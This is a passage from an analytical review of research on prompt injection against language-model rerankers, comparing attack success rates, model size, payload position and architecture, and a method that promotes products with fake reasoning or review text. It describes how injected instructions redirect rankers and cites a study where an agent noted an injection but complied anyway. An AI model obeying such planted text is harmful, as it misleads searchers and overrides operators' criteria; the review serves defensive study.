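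They also argue that even the configurations most resistant to one payload remain highly vulnerable to the other. This is true of Qwen3-1.7B in pairwise ranking, where the success rates are 3.1 and 99.8 per cent, but not of the two smallest Qwen3 models in listwise ranking, where neither payload reached 30 per cent. A model that ordered its four labels at random would put the target first a quarter of the time, so those listwise rates may reflect erratic ranking more than models following the injected instructions.

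A smaller test moved the criterion-replacing instruction to the start of the passage, partly to check whether the attack would still work if the software cut off the end. In pairwise ranking, the success rate stayed at 70 per cent or higher for three of the four models. For Qwen3-32B it fell from 95.1 to 58.8 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the vulnerability as "position-agnostic". In listwise ranking, all four models still put the target first in more than 91 per cent of trials.

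### What a success rate of 91 per cent means

Qwen3-8B switched to the target in 3,742 of 4,096 pairwise trials (91.4 per cent) with the task-replacing instruction and in 1,097 (26.8 per cent) with the criterion-replacing instruction. All of these trials were comparisons that the target had lost when the text was clean. The percentages do not measure the share of searches that an attacker could affect, or the chance that a page would reach the top of a list of 100. To reach the top by pairwise ranking, a passage usually has to win many comparisons, some against stronger competitors.

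The number of trials also makes the results look more precise than they are. The 2019 set has only 43 judged queries, or about 95 trials per query. The margin of error around 91.4 per cent would be less than one percentage point if all 4,096 trials were independent, and about eight points if every trial on the same query had the same outcome. The true margin is somewhere between. The 2020 set, which has 54 other queries, gives some reassurance because no rate in the table changes by more than about seven points there.

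The attack success rate excludes invalid outputs, and excluding them can change the result more than sampling error does. In pairwise ranking, every model returned a readable choice in all 4,096 trials. In listwise ranking with the task-replacing instruction, Llama-3.3-70B returned 3,482 readable outputs, and the attack succeeded in 2,749 of them. That is 78.9 per cent of the readable outputs, the figure in the table, but 67 per cent of all 4,096 trials.

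The most extreme case is Gemma-3-27B, whose listwise success rate of 97.6 per cent under the criterion-replacing instruction comes from only 293 valid trials, 286 of them successes. Qian and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 3,803 trials. If they all ran but produced unusable text, the target came first in 7 per cent of attempts. Yin and colleagues later obtained 4,077 readable outputs from the same model, with a success rate of 99.4 per cent, so the low number of valid trials was probably due to a fault in the original run.

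Leaving out invalid outputs is reasonable when measuring which passage a model ranks higher. But an unreadable ranking is also a failure for an operator, because the software must query the model again or fall back on the first-stage order. The attack success rate does not count these failures.

### Two case studies

The main experiment uses pairs and sets of four, so Qian and colleagues added two tests that are closer to real search. One used ten queries on popular topics, including "weather tomorrow", "iphone 16" and "best travel destinations". For each query, they took Google's top ten pages and had Llama-3-8B or Llama-3-70B rank the raw pages by pairwise comparison. They then added a payload to the end of the page the model had ranked last and had the model rank the pages again. They call the payload the "Shift Definition Attack", which appears to be an earlier name for the criterion-replacing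 instruction.

They repeated this with 11 ranking prompts. Depending on the prompt, the average shift was 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 to 2.25 places with the 70-billion-parameter model. The averages over all the prompts were 3.5 and 1.5 places, so a page that starts tenth would end up around sixth or seventh with the smaller model and eighth or ninth with the larger one. These gains are much smaller than those in the main experiment, where the attack almost always succeeded. This is also a frozen-context result, since Google had ranked only the clean pages.

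The larger model was clearly more robust here, contrary to the paper's main conclusion about size. The evidence is limited on both sides of that comparison. Results varied widely between queries, with a standard deviation often as large as the average. The larger model's averages also include 0.88, 1.38 and 1.88, which are possible averages of eight whole numbers but not of ten, so two queries may be missing. This experiment also used two Llama models that are not in the main table, and whole web pages, which are much longer than MS MARCO passages. Either difference could explain the reversal, but the study did not test them separately.

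The other case study measured damage to a full ranking. Qian and colleagues took the top 100 retrieved passages for the TREC queries and added a payload to every passage with a human grade of 0. On the 2019 queries, nDCG@10 fell from 0.693 to 0.105 with Llama-3-8B and from 0.743 to 0.074 with Llama-3-70B. On the 2020 queries, it fell from 0.602 to 0.031 with the 8B model and from 0.698 to 0.019 with the 70B model. For scores to be this low, irrelevant passages must have filled nearly all of the top ten. BM25 alone would have produced a far better ranking on the 2019 queries.

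In this test, the larger model's score fell more, both in absolute terms and as a share of its clean score. However, Yin and colleagues point out that the paper does not specify which payload or ranking method produced these numbers. A single seller also could not carry out this attack, because they control only one candidate.

### Confusion about boundaries and priorities

Qian and colleagues attribute their results to two weaknesses. In what they call boundary confusion, the model fails to distinguish a passage's content from instructions. In priority confusion, it stops applying the operator's criteria when another instruction conflicts with them.

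The paper's data do support the more basic claim that the models respond to what the payload means. The paper reports no control trials with harmless text of the same length, but the two payloads partly serve as controls for each other. Both contain the marker, are a few lines long and were placed at the end of the passage. With Qwen3-1.7B in pairwise ranking, one changed 99.8 per cent of the choices and the other 3.1 per cent. Added length or an odd-looking string cannot explain that gap. The four-passage tests are also evidence against simple disruption, since a model that had merely lost track of its task would not choose the target more than 90 per cent of the time.

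Each trial records only a final choice, so it is much harder to tell whether the failure comes from boundaries or priorities. A model might take the payload for the operator's words, or it might represent the payload as part of the passage and follow it anyway. With the criterion-replacing instruction, it might even treat the claim of relevance as evidence about the passage. All three would produce the same label. In the paper's printed example, the payload also imitates the end of the passage, so the prompt itself makes the boundary unclear. Separating the explanations would require tests such as keeping the payload fixed while varying how clearly the prompt marks where each passage ends.

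Research outside ranking treats the two weaknesses as distinct. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, describes separating instructions from data as related to instruction priority but distinct from it. *Control Illusion* (2025) shows that priority can fail even when there is no passage. It gave models openly conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message. The system prompt is supposed to take precedence, but most models followed its instruction in only 9.6 to 45.8 per cent of responses. Larger models did not reliably do better, as GPT-4o averaged 40.8 per cent and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 45.8 per cent.

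A model can also identify an injected instruction and still act on it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) cite an earlier study in which Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the ranking experiment, worked as an agent with outside tools. The study examined 634 steps in which a detector reading the model's internal state correctly flagged an injection in the input. In 47 per cent of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action. Boundary confusion does not explain those cases well, although an agent that writes out its reasoning may behave differently from a reranker that returns one letter.

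Gupta and Tembey's own experiments on two newer models point to the same conclusion. They compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3.6-35B, a detector trained to spot injected text scored 0.90 on attacks that failed and 0.64 on attacks that succeeded. A detector that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the original instruction scored 0.69 on the failures and 0.95 on the successes. An injection's presence and its influence on the answer seem to leave different traces in the model, and a test that records only the chosen passage doesn't measure either of them.

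In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to locate that influence by replacing a complying model's internal state at one layer with the average state from runs in which the model had resisted the attack. A simple classifier could detect an attack from the first layer onwards, but the replacement had little effect until late in the network, where it reversed compliance in 77 to 92 per cent of cases. Those attacks were mostly in the user's message. When the instructions were in retrieved content, as in reranking, the replacement reversed compliance in only 43.3 per cent of cases. A random change of the same size did equally well, so their evidence is weakest for this kind of attack.

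Qian and colleagues suggest three defences but do not test them: a separate channel for trusted prompts, training on examples of both payloads, and software that looks for manipulative text. A separate channel would help a model that mistakes passage text for the operator's instructions, but a model that follows instructions even after identifying them as part of the passage would also need training to ignore them.

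## February 2026: a repetition tests model size, position and architecture

In Qian and colleagues' main tests, larger models were mostly easier to mislead, but in their small web-search test the larger of two Llama models was harder to mislead. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, by Yin and colleagues, repeats the main tests with the released code and extends them to smaller models, two other model designs, four more collections and full rankings of 100 passages. The University of Queensland, where Yin and colleagues work, lists the paper in the proceedings of SIGIR 2026, an information-retrieval conference in Melbourne that July. The listed title includes a new subtitle that parodies an injected instruction.

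### The original rates mostly held up

The repetition used the same payloads, ranking methods, number of trials and eight models. Yin and colleagues ran it on different graphics processors, with a newer version of the software that runs the models. They also had to choose some settings that the original paper does not report, such as the numerical precision.

On the 2019 queries, with the payload at the end of the passage, the two studies' attack success rates differed by an average of 2.2 to 2.4 percentage points in pairwise ranking and 3.4 to 5.9 points in setwise ranking. Qwen3-8B accounts for most of the difference with the criterion-replacing instruction. Its rate fell from 26.8 to 8.0 per cent in pairwise ranking and rose from 61.7 to 83.8 per cent in setwise ranking. Without Qwen3-8B, the average pairwise difference for that payload would be 0.1 points.

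The same two shifts appear with the 2020 queries, so the choice of queries probably didn't cause them. Yin and colleagues suspect small differences in the computing environment. A rate can evidently move by 20 points when a different team runs the same code on the same model, so small gaps between models in either study mean little.

Results for listwise ranking were less stable, mainly because the original task-replacing prompt for that method contained an error that led models to write invalid output. Yin and colleagues consulted the original researchers and used a corrected version. The success rate then rose from 16.3 to 30.2 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B, but fell from 78.9 to 54.6 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and from 59.3 to 40.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Gemma-3-27B produced 3,815 readable rankings, up from 256 in the original run, with nearly the same success rate.

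The correction did not fix the unreadable output. Llama-3.3-70B produced only 2,919 readable rankings, fewer than in the original study, and the target came first in 1,595 of them, or 39 per cent of all attempts. The criterion-replacing instruction still did better than the corrected task-replacing one in seven of the eight models, so the error had not created that difference. Because the corrected wording no longer matched the pairwise and setwise versions, Yin and colleagues say they leave the listwise task-replacing results out of their later analyses, but they included them in some of the averages they used to compare architectures.

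### Size, and a very small exception

The table shows the new attack success rates on the 2019 queries, with the payload at the end of the passage, for the two model families that come in several sizes. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the task-replacing instruction and the second for the criterion-replacing one.

| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise, criterion-replacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
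| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9 / 75.3 | 75.5 / 36.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 / 3.3 | 73.0 / 70.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 / 8.0 | 87.2 / 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0 / 98.2 | 88.9 / 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 / 95.4 | 90.0 / 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6 / 3.9 | 8.2 / 0.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2 / 38.2 | 56.0 / 39.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5 / 91.6 | 94.2 / 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 / 71.0 | 94.9 / 90.5 | 99.4 |

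Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable, and most columns of their results support this. But the increase seems abrupt rather than gradual. With the criterion-replacing instruction in pairwise ranking, Qwen3's rate rises from 8 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 98 per cent at 14 billion. Gemma-3's rate rises most between 4 and 12 billion. After these jumps the rates have little room to rise, and Gemma-3's rate in the same test falls by about 20 points between 12 and 27 billion, as it did in the original study.

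Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, is an exception to the pattern. It switched to the target in nearly every pairwise trial with the task-replacing instruction. With the criterion-replacing instruction, it switched in 75 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent for the model almost three times its size.

A low attack success rate in a tiny model is also weak evidence of safety. Gemma-3-1B often fails to write valid output and ranks clean passages worse than BM25 does. A model that can barely follow the operator's instructions is unlikely to follow an injected one, especially one that requires it to rank passages by a new definition of relevance. Larger models probably appear more vulnerable partly because they are better at following instructions of any kind.

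Early research on prompt injection outside ranking also found that more capable models were more vulnerable. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.64 between attack success and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Newer results do not show the same pattern. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which draws on a public competition to attack tool-using models, the correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test was −0.31 and not statistically significant. Model family and training mattered more. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of tool-using models, one measure of attack success was 26.3 per cent for GPT-5, 12.6 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

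These results suggest that training can remove the link between capability and vulnerability. They don't refute the trend in ranking, because an agent following a stray command is doing a different task from a reranker picking a letter. All the models in the ranking study date from 2025 or earlier, so its size effect may be limited to that generation.

### The start or the end of a passage

Qian and colleagues had moved one payload in four models and described the weakness as independent of position. Yin and colleagues tested both payloads at the start and end of the passage in every model. In pairwise ranking, position usually made little difference. Qwen3-32B was again the outlier. Its rate for the criterion-replacing instruction was 95.4 per cent at the end of the passage and 57.9 per cent at the start, almost the same drop as in the original study. Yin and colleagues suggest that pairwise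 ranking is less sensitive to position because a prompt with two passages contains less other text to dilute the instruction.

Position mattered more when the model saw four passages and chose one. For most Qwen3 models, the criterion-replacing instruction succeeded about 20 points more often at the end of the passage than at the start. The task-replacing instruction had a similar advantage at the end in the Gemma-3 family. But for Qwen3-32B, the criterion-replacing instruction succeeded slightly more often at the start (99.3 per cent) than at the end (96.3 per cent). Cutting off the ends of passages would therefore be an unreliable defence, at least for the larger models.

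### From changed choices to damaged rankings

Yin and colleagues also tested complete rankings. For each TREC query, BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages and the language model reranked the top 100. It used the setwise method with sets of four, which had shown the highest overall attack success and needs fewer model calls than comparing all pairs. Yin and colleagues scored the ranking with nDCG@10, then added a payload to every candidate that human assessors had graded 0, left the relevant passages unchanged, and ran the reranker again.

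The setwise method here uses heapsort, which arranges the passages in a tree and moves the winner of each small comparison up. All the grade-0 (irrelevant) passages carry payloads, and none of the relevant ones do. When a relevant passage is compared with an irrelevant one, a model that follows the payload moves the irrelevant one up. A model that always followed the payloads would therefore rank every irrelevant passage above every relevant one.

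Across 15 models, two payloads and two positions, the attacks lowered mean nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries from 0.658 to 0.295. BM25 alone scored 0.506, so reranking under attack was, on average, much worse than not reranking.

That average includes Gemma-3-1B, which scored only 0.233 before any attack, and two Flan-T5 models whose scores did not fall. For the other 12 models, the mean fell from 0.691 to 0.235. Of the 48 attacks on these models, 47 left the ranking below BM25. In the exception, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.517 with the task-replacing instruction at the start of the passage.

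The study's measure of loss is the clean score minus the average of the four attacked scores. Qwen3-14B scored 0.7459 on clean passages. With the task-replacing instruction it scored 0.1404 (payload at the end) and 0.2469 (at the start), and with the criterion-replacing instruction 0.1797 and 0.2043. Its loss is

$$0.7459 - \frac{0.1404 + 0.2469 + 0.1797 + 0.2043}{4} = 0.7459 - 0.1928 = 0.5531$$

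The next table gives the same calculation for ten of the models. The last column divides the loss by the clean score.

| Model | Clean nDCG@10 | Mean under attack | Loss | Loss as share of clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.249 | 0.301 | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.193 | 0.553 | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.244 | 0.472 | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.737 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 80% |
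| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.406 | 0.267 | 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.173 | 0.547 | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.660 | 0.259 | 0.401 | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.144 | 0.585 | 80% |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.660 | 0.670 | −0.010 | −2% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.700 | −0.005 | −1% |

Yin and colleagues take the losses as further evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable. But a better ranker starts with a higher score, so it loses more even if the attack brings every model down to the same level. The models at the two ends of the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, fell to almost the same average under attack, 0.249 and 0.244. The larger model lost 0.17 more because it started 0.17 higher.

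The explanation fails for Gemma-3, whose 27-billion-parameter model started only 0.05 above the 4-billion one and finished 0.23 below it. Llama-3.3-70B also started above Llama-3-8B and finished below it, which agrees with the original study's full-ranking test but not its web-search test. Those two Llama models are from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them. Size does affect rankings in some families, but the raw losses exaggerate the effect.

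A payload at the end of the passage did more damage on average than one at the start in 14 of the 15 models, by 0.11 among those 14. The effect of position was about twice as large with the task-replacing instruction as with the criterion-replacing one. Llama-3.1-8B is the most striking case, scoring 0.162 with the task-replacing instruction at the end and 0.517 with it at the start. The two payloads did almost the same damage overall, with means 0.009 apart, but models differed in which one hurt them more. The task-replacing instruction was far worse for Qwen3-0.6B, and the criterion-replacing one was worse for Llama-3.3-70B.

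The original paper reports that Llama-3-8B's score fell to 0.105, but doesn't name the payload or the ranking method. Yin and colleagues compare this with their 0.157 for the task-replacing instruction at the end of the passage, but their 0.106 for the criterion-replacing instruction in the same position is much closer. This suggests that Qian and colleagues used the criterion-replacing payload, though the match could be a coincidence because the two studies' clean scores differ by 0.03.

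An attacker would have to edit every irrelevant candidate, as in the original test, and would first need to know which ones were irrelevant. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unlikely in practice and call for more realistic tests.

Moving a single worthless passage to the top of a perfect ranking, with the others left in order, lowers nDCG@10 by at most 0.37. That maximum occurs when a query has just one relevant passage. If the ideal top ten all have the same grade, the fall is 0.22. The 12 models that could rank and did not resist the attack lost an average of 0.46, a larger drop than a single promoted passage could cause.

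### Why Flan-T5 resisted

Flan-T5, which Google released in 2022, is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the whole prompt, and each token can draw on the text before and after it. A separate decoder then writes the answer. Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama are decoder-only models, in which each token can draw only on earlier text.

Yin and colleagues report average attack success rates of 3.2 per cent for Flan-T5-Large and 3.3 per cent for Flan-T5-XL, and describe these as an order of magnitude below those of decoder-only models of similar size. The averages are not quite comparable, because the Flan-T5 averages exclude listwise ranking, where the models gave no valid output, while the decoder-only averages include it. The next table excludes listwise ranking for every model and averages the remaining eight rates (two payloads at two positions, in pairwise and setwise ranking).

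| Model | Parameters | Published average | Average without listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.8 billion | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 billion | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 43.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 34.8% | 45.9% |

The fairer comparison makes Flan-T5 look better against three of the four decoder-only models. The exception is Gemma-3-1B, whose rate is a little over twice Flan-T5-Large's, but it can hardly rank passages. Flan-T5-Large ranks clean passages well, with an nDCG@10 of 0.660 compared with 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, so its resistance is not just a result of being unable to rank.

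Yin and colleagues give two possible reasons. Decoder-only models may favour recent text, which helps an instruction that comes late in the prompt, whereas an encoder can weigh the prompt as a whole. Flan-T5 also learned in pre-training to fill in missing stretches of text, which may have made it more sensitive to a passage that suddenly stops making sense.

The position results fit the first reason poorly. If a preference for recent text were the main weakness of decoder-only models, an instruction at the start of a passage should be far less effective. Yet with the task-replacing instruction at the start, Qwen3-0.6B still switched in 99.8 per cent of pairwise trials. Flan-T5 itself was more vulnerable at the end of the passage in all eight comparisons. The largest gap was in Flan-T5-Large's setwise rate with the task-replacing instruction, which was 7.3 per cent at the end and 0.1 per cent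 at the start. These rates are low, but they suggest that position affects Flan-T5.

Another possibility is that Flan-T5 is worse at following unfamiliar instructions. Its listwise failures suggest this, because it could not produce the required list even from clean passages. The architecture can support listwise ranking, however. *ListT5* (2024) presents a reranker designed and trained for that task and based on T5, the model from which Google developed Flan-T5.

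*FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence on instruction following. Experts narrowed the detailed definitions of relevance that TREC writes for its human assessors, so that some relevant documents no longer qualified. The study then tested whether models moved those documents down. Scores run from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning no response to the change. Flan-T5-Large scored 4.7, while Mistral-7B-instruct, a decoder-only model about nine times its size, scored 10.1. Llama-2-7B-chat, also decoder-only, scored 1.7. Flan-T5-Large thus responds to a changed definition of relevance, though weakly, and decoder-only models do not always do better.

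Weaker instruction following seems at least as plausible as the architectural explanation, and both could be true. A model might be good at picking a label from a short list, which is all the pairwise and setwise prompts require, but poor at following a strange rule about a marker in the middle of a passage. That would produce good rankings on clean passages and low attack rates.

The study can't separate the explanations because Flan-T5 is its only encoder-decoder family and also its oldest, with different training data from all the others. A better test would compare models with different architectures and the same training. The results show resistance only to two payloads taken from a study of other models, not to added text in general. Two years earlier, Parry and colleagues had moved passages up the rankings of monoT5, another T5-based reranker, by adding single words that were not instructions.

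An operator who chooses Flan-T5-XL over Qwen3-14B gets a score about 0.05 lower on clean passages but about 0.5 higher when all the irrelevant passages carry these payloads.

Yin and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. This design gave no protection. The average attack success rate was 84.8 per cent, compared with 83.6 per cent for Qwen3-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

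Despite their similar averages, the two models differed widely in some conditions. With the criterion-replacing instruction at the start of a passage, the mixture-of-experts model switched in 97.0 per cent of pairwise trials and Qwen3-32B in 57.9 per cent. In listwise ranking with the payload at the end, the mixture-of-experts model had the lower rate, 69.9 per cent compared with 97.2 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The mixture-of-experts model also had the largest nDCG loss of all 15 models, and was the only one for which payloads at the start did more damage on average than payloads at the end. Its vulnerability was much closer to that of models of its full size than to that of models with about 3 billion parameters, but this is a single example.

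### Other subjects and document lengths

Yin and colleagues repeated the choice tests on four BEIR collections: biomedical articles (TREC-COVID), arguments (Touché-2020), scientific claims (SciFact) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). Across models, attack success rates on BEIR correlated closely with those on the TREC Deep Learning sets (0.969), though they were slightly lower for every model.

This is good evidence that a model's weakness carries over from one collection to another. The correlation is less precise than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.0003 implies that it was calculated from only about seven models. A high correlation also means only that the models more vulnerable on one set tend to be more vulnerable on the other, not that models are equally vulnerable on all collections.

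The attack succeeded most often on DBpedia, which has the shortest documents, at 50 words on average. It succeeded less often on Touché-2020, where documents average 292 words, than on TREC-COVID, where they average 161. Yin and colleagues suggest that a payload has less influence when it makes up a smaller part of the text. SciFact doesn't fit this pattern, because its documents average 214 words but its success rates were lower than Touché-2020's. Yin and colleagues attribute this to SciFact's relevance labels, which are only yes or no. The experiment builds each set of candidates from different grades, so a collection with two grades gives less varied sets. This explanation is possible, but the four collections differ in subject, length and grading, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters.

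The payload also affects which collections are most vulnerable. When Tamber and Lin pasted the query into random passages, SciFact was one of the most vulnerable collections they tested, far more so than MS MARCO. With fixed instructions, it is among the more resistant. Unlike a pasted query, an instruction to the model looks equally out of place in any collection.

The attack changed more choices on DBpedia than on the 2019 TREC set, but it reduced nDCG@10 less in the full rankings. Yin and colleagues attribute this to steeper declines in better-performing models. That cannot fully explain the difference if the same models ranked both collections, but a similar argument applies to the collections. Rerankers usually score lower on DBpedia than on the TREC set even without an attack, so their scores have less room to fall. If an attack lowered one ranking's nDCG@10 from 0.45 to 0.15 and another's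 from 0.72 to 0.15, the losses would be 0.30 and 0.57, even though the model had followed the injected instructions to the same extent in both.

The two tests also measure different things. The attack success rate counts every switch to the target equally, even one from a barely related passage to an irrelevant one. In the ranking test, a switch lowers nDCG@10 only if it pushes a relevant passage down within the top ten or out of it.

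### How much rankings move when nobody attacks

Language-model rerankers are somewhat unstable even with clean passages, so an attack's effect is meaningful only if it exceeds this variation. The variation comes partly from the order of the input passages. When comparing passages in pairs, a model may rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. A sorting algorithm that assumes consistent comparisons can then produce different rankings from different starting orders.

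In *ResRank* (2026), a listwise reranker performed best with passages in BM25's order, worse in random order, and worst in reverse order. The paper attributes this to the model's decoder-only design, which processes each passage without access to later ones. The T5-based reranker in *ListT5* was less sensitive to order. When the researchers shuffled BM25's top 100 passages, the reranker's average nDCG@10 on five collections fell by 0.004 with one sorting method and 0.012 with another.

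Small changes in nDCG can accompany larger changes in what a system does with the ranking. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) studied models that score up to 20 passages in one prompt, after which the software keeps those above a threshold. They shuffled the same candidates ten times and compared the sets of passages kept. Five trained models had nDCG@10 scores within 0.010 of one another, but the average overlap between sets kept under different orders ranged from 0.66 for the least stable model to 0.84 for the most stable, where 1 means identical. Even without an attack, a page near the threshold could enter or miss a generator's prompt because of its place in the input.

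Frohmann and colleagues measured this by comparing complete rankings as well. Their index is

$$\tau\text{-PSI} = \frac{1 - \bar{\tau}}{2}$$

where $\bar{\tau}$ is the average Kendall correlation between rankings from different input orders. Kendall's measure compares how many pairs of passages two rankings put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. The index is 0 if every input order gives the same ranking, 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated and 1 for exact reversal.

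Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Distributing BM25's candidates more evenly among the groups of 20 raised nDCG@10 by 0.052 but did not measurably stabilise the decisions. Training helped more. Frohmann and colleagues showed a model the same passages in two orders and penalised it when a passage's score changed. A second model then answered questions from the top-scoring passages. Its answer changed between orders in 12.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 14.9 to 16.4 per cent for three other training methods that also accounted for order. The researchers did not test whether this training protects against injected text, and a model could still give a passage containing such text the same undeserved score in every position.

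Ordinary instability of this kind is far too small to explain the losses of 0.27 to 0.59 among the 12 vulnerable models, but it matters more for Flan-T5. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues report a control with harmless text of the same length, so some of Flan-T5's 3 per cent attack success may come from choices that any edit would have flipped. Its small gains in nDCG under attack are also close to the size of the changes from shuffling, though some are statistically significant. The gains could arise if Flan-T5 treats the payload as unrelated to the query, because adding it to the irrelevant passages would then make them look even less relevant.

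## February 2026: payloads written as reasoning and as reviews

Qian and colleagues tested fixed instructions that tell a model which passage to choose. A seller can instead give the model reasons to prefer an item. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on lists of products, using a method they call CORE. They posted the paper in February 2026 and a revised version in October.

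### Reasons instead of orders

CORE adds text, called a payload, to the end of the target product's listing. A string payload is a short run of word fragments and symbols that makes no sense to people. A reasoning payload is a step-by-step argument that covers the type of product and the features that matter, then concludes that the target is the best buy. A review payload presents much the same argument but is written as if by a customer who has bought and compared several products. Jin and colleagues revised the payloads after seeing the resulting rankings.

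The reasoning and review payloads can work without containing an instruction because the operator has already asked the model to form a preference, and the payload supplies grounds for one. In these tests, the prompt also instructed the model to use only the information in the listings. A claim that the target outperforms its rivals is part of that information, and the model has no way to check it.

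A model might also continue from a reasoning payload as if it had written the payload itself, since the paper's printed example resembles the running commentary that some models write while working through a problem. Jin and colleagues did not test this.

### ProductBench and its starting rate of zero

The test set, ProductBench, covers 15 Amazon categories with 200 products in each. Every product comes with ten results from Amazon's search, and the tenth result is the target. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 Pro, Claude-4 and Grok-3, and measured how often the target reached the top five, the top three and first place.

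Before any text is added, the promotion rate is 0 per cent at all three cut-offs. Jin and colleagues explain that models largely keep the order in which the search engine returned the products, so the last one has almost no chance of rising. They describe this position effect with the equation

$$\log P(\text{first}) = f - \lambda k + c$$

where *f* is the strength of the product's text for the query, *k* is its starting position, λ is the penalty for each place further down, and *c* is a constant. In their illustration, λ is 0.3 and *k* is 10, which gives a chance of up to 5 per cent. They assumed this value of λ and did not measure it.

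A 5 per cent chance would put about ten of the 200 targets in a category first, and more in the top five, so the explanation does not imply the reported zeros. The paper says that it uses "the original ranking as the baseline". If that means Amazon's order, the rate is zero by definition, because a product in tenth place is not in the top five. The rate would then not measure how often the models move the last product up without an injection.

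### Results by payload and model

The table gives the results for Home & Kitchen, the category that Jin and colleagues used for most of their additional tests. Each cell shows the percentages of targets that reached the top five, the top three and first place.

| Model | String | Reasoning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.0 / 45.5 / 33.0 | 92.0 / 87.0 / 81.0 | 89.5 / 85.0 / 79.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 53.5 / 43.0 / 31.0 | 88.5 / 84.0 / 77.5 | 94.5 / 89.5 / 83.5 |
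| Claude-4 | 58.0 / 46.5 / 34.0 | 95.0 / 90.0 / 83.5 | 93.5 / 89.0 / 82.0 |
| Grok-3 | 51.5 / 42.0 / 30.5 | 88.0 / 83.0 / 77.0 | 90.5 / 85.0 / 78.5 |

Ordering ten products at random would put the target in the top five 50 per cent of the time, in the top three 30 per cent, and first 10 per cent. The top-five rates for strings are close to chance, so part of their effect could come from nonsense text causing the model to stop following Amazon's order. Their first-place rates are about three times chance, which this disruption alone would not explain. Reasoning and review payloads are far above chance at every cut-off. The study has no control with ordinary text of the same length, so its results don't separate the effect of the argument from that of a longer, more detailed listing.

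The paper's headline figures are 91.4 per cent for the top five, 86.6 per cent for the top three and 80.3 per cent for first place. Jin and colleagues describe these as averages across all 15 categories with the best strategy. But they match, to one decimal place, the average of all the reasoning and review results in the table above, which covers both payloads in one category. Using only the better payload for each model in that category would give 93.0, 87.9 and 81.6 per cent. The description seems to be wrong, but the error is small and makes the method look slightly weaker.

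Jin and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o and Claude-4 respond more to reasoning, and Gemini-2.5 and Grok-3 more to reviews. Only Gemini-2.5's stronger response to reviews looks reasonably secure. The Home & Kitchen results fit all four claims, but the differences are mostly small. Each rate comes from 200 trials, so a rate of 92 per cent has a margin of error of about four points. In Tools & Home Improvement, Claude-4 responded more to reviews and Grok-3 more to reasoning. With GPT-4o, reviews put more targets first than reasoning did in nine of ten further categories. The paper also gives a second set of Home & Kitchen results for Claude-4, in which reviews did better than reasoning.

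In another experiment, Jin and colleagues made the payloads compete directly, giving each of three products a different kind and testing all six orders. Averaged over those orders, the product with the review came first in about 55 per cent of trials with every model, the one with the reasoning in about 40 per cent, and the one with the string in about 5 per cent. These averages show no sign of the supposed differences between models.

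Starting position still mattered a great deal. The product with the reasoning payload won 62 to 68 per cent of trials when it started at the top of the list, but only 19 to 38 per cent from the other two places. The rates of around 80 per cent in the main test therefore depend on only one seller adding a payload. If several did, the search engine's original order would again help decide the winner.

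### Comparison with earlier methods

Jin and colleagues compared CORE with four older methods that had produced conflicting results in product ranking. In Home & Kitchen, the best of the four, Rank Anything First, put the target first in 41 to 48.5 per cent of trials. The comparison favours CORE because a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the text for the older methods, while CORE revised its reasoning and review payloads using rankings from the model under test.

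A separate transfer test allows a fairer comparison. Jin and colleagues revised the payloads using GPT-4o's rankings, then gave them to the other three models unchanged. The table shows the percentage of targets that ranked first.

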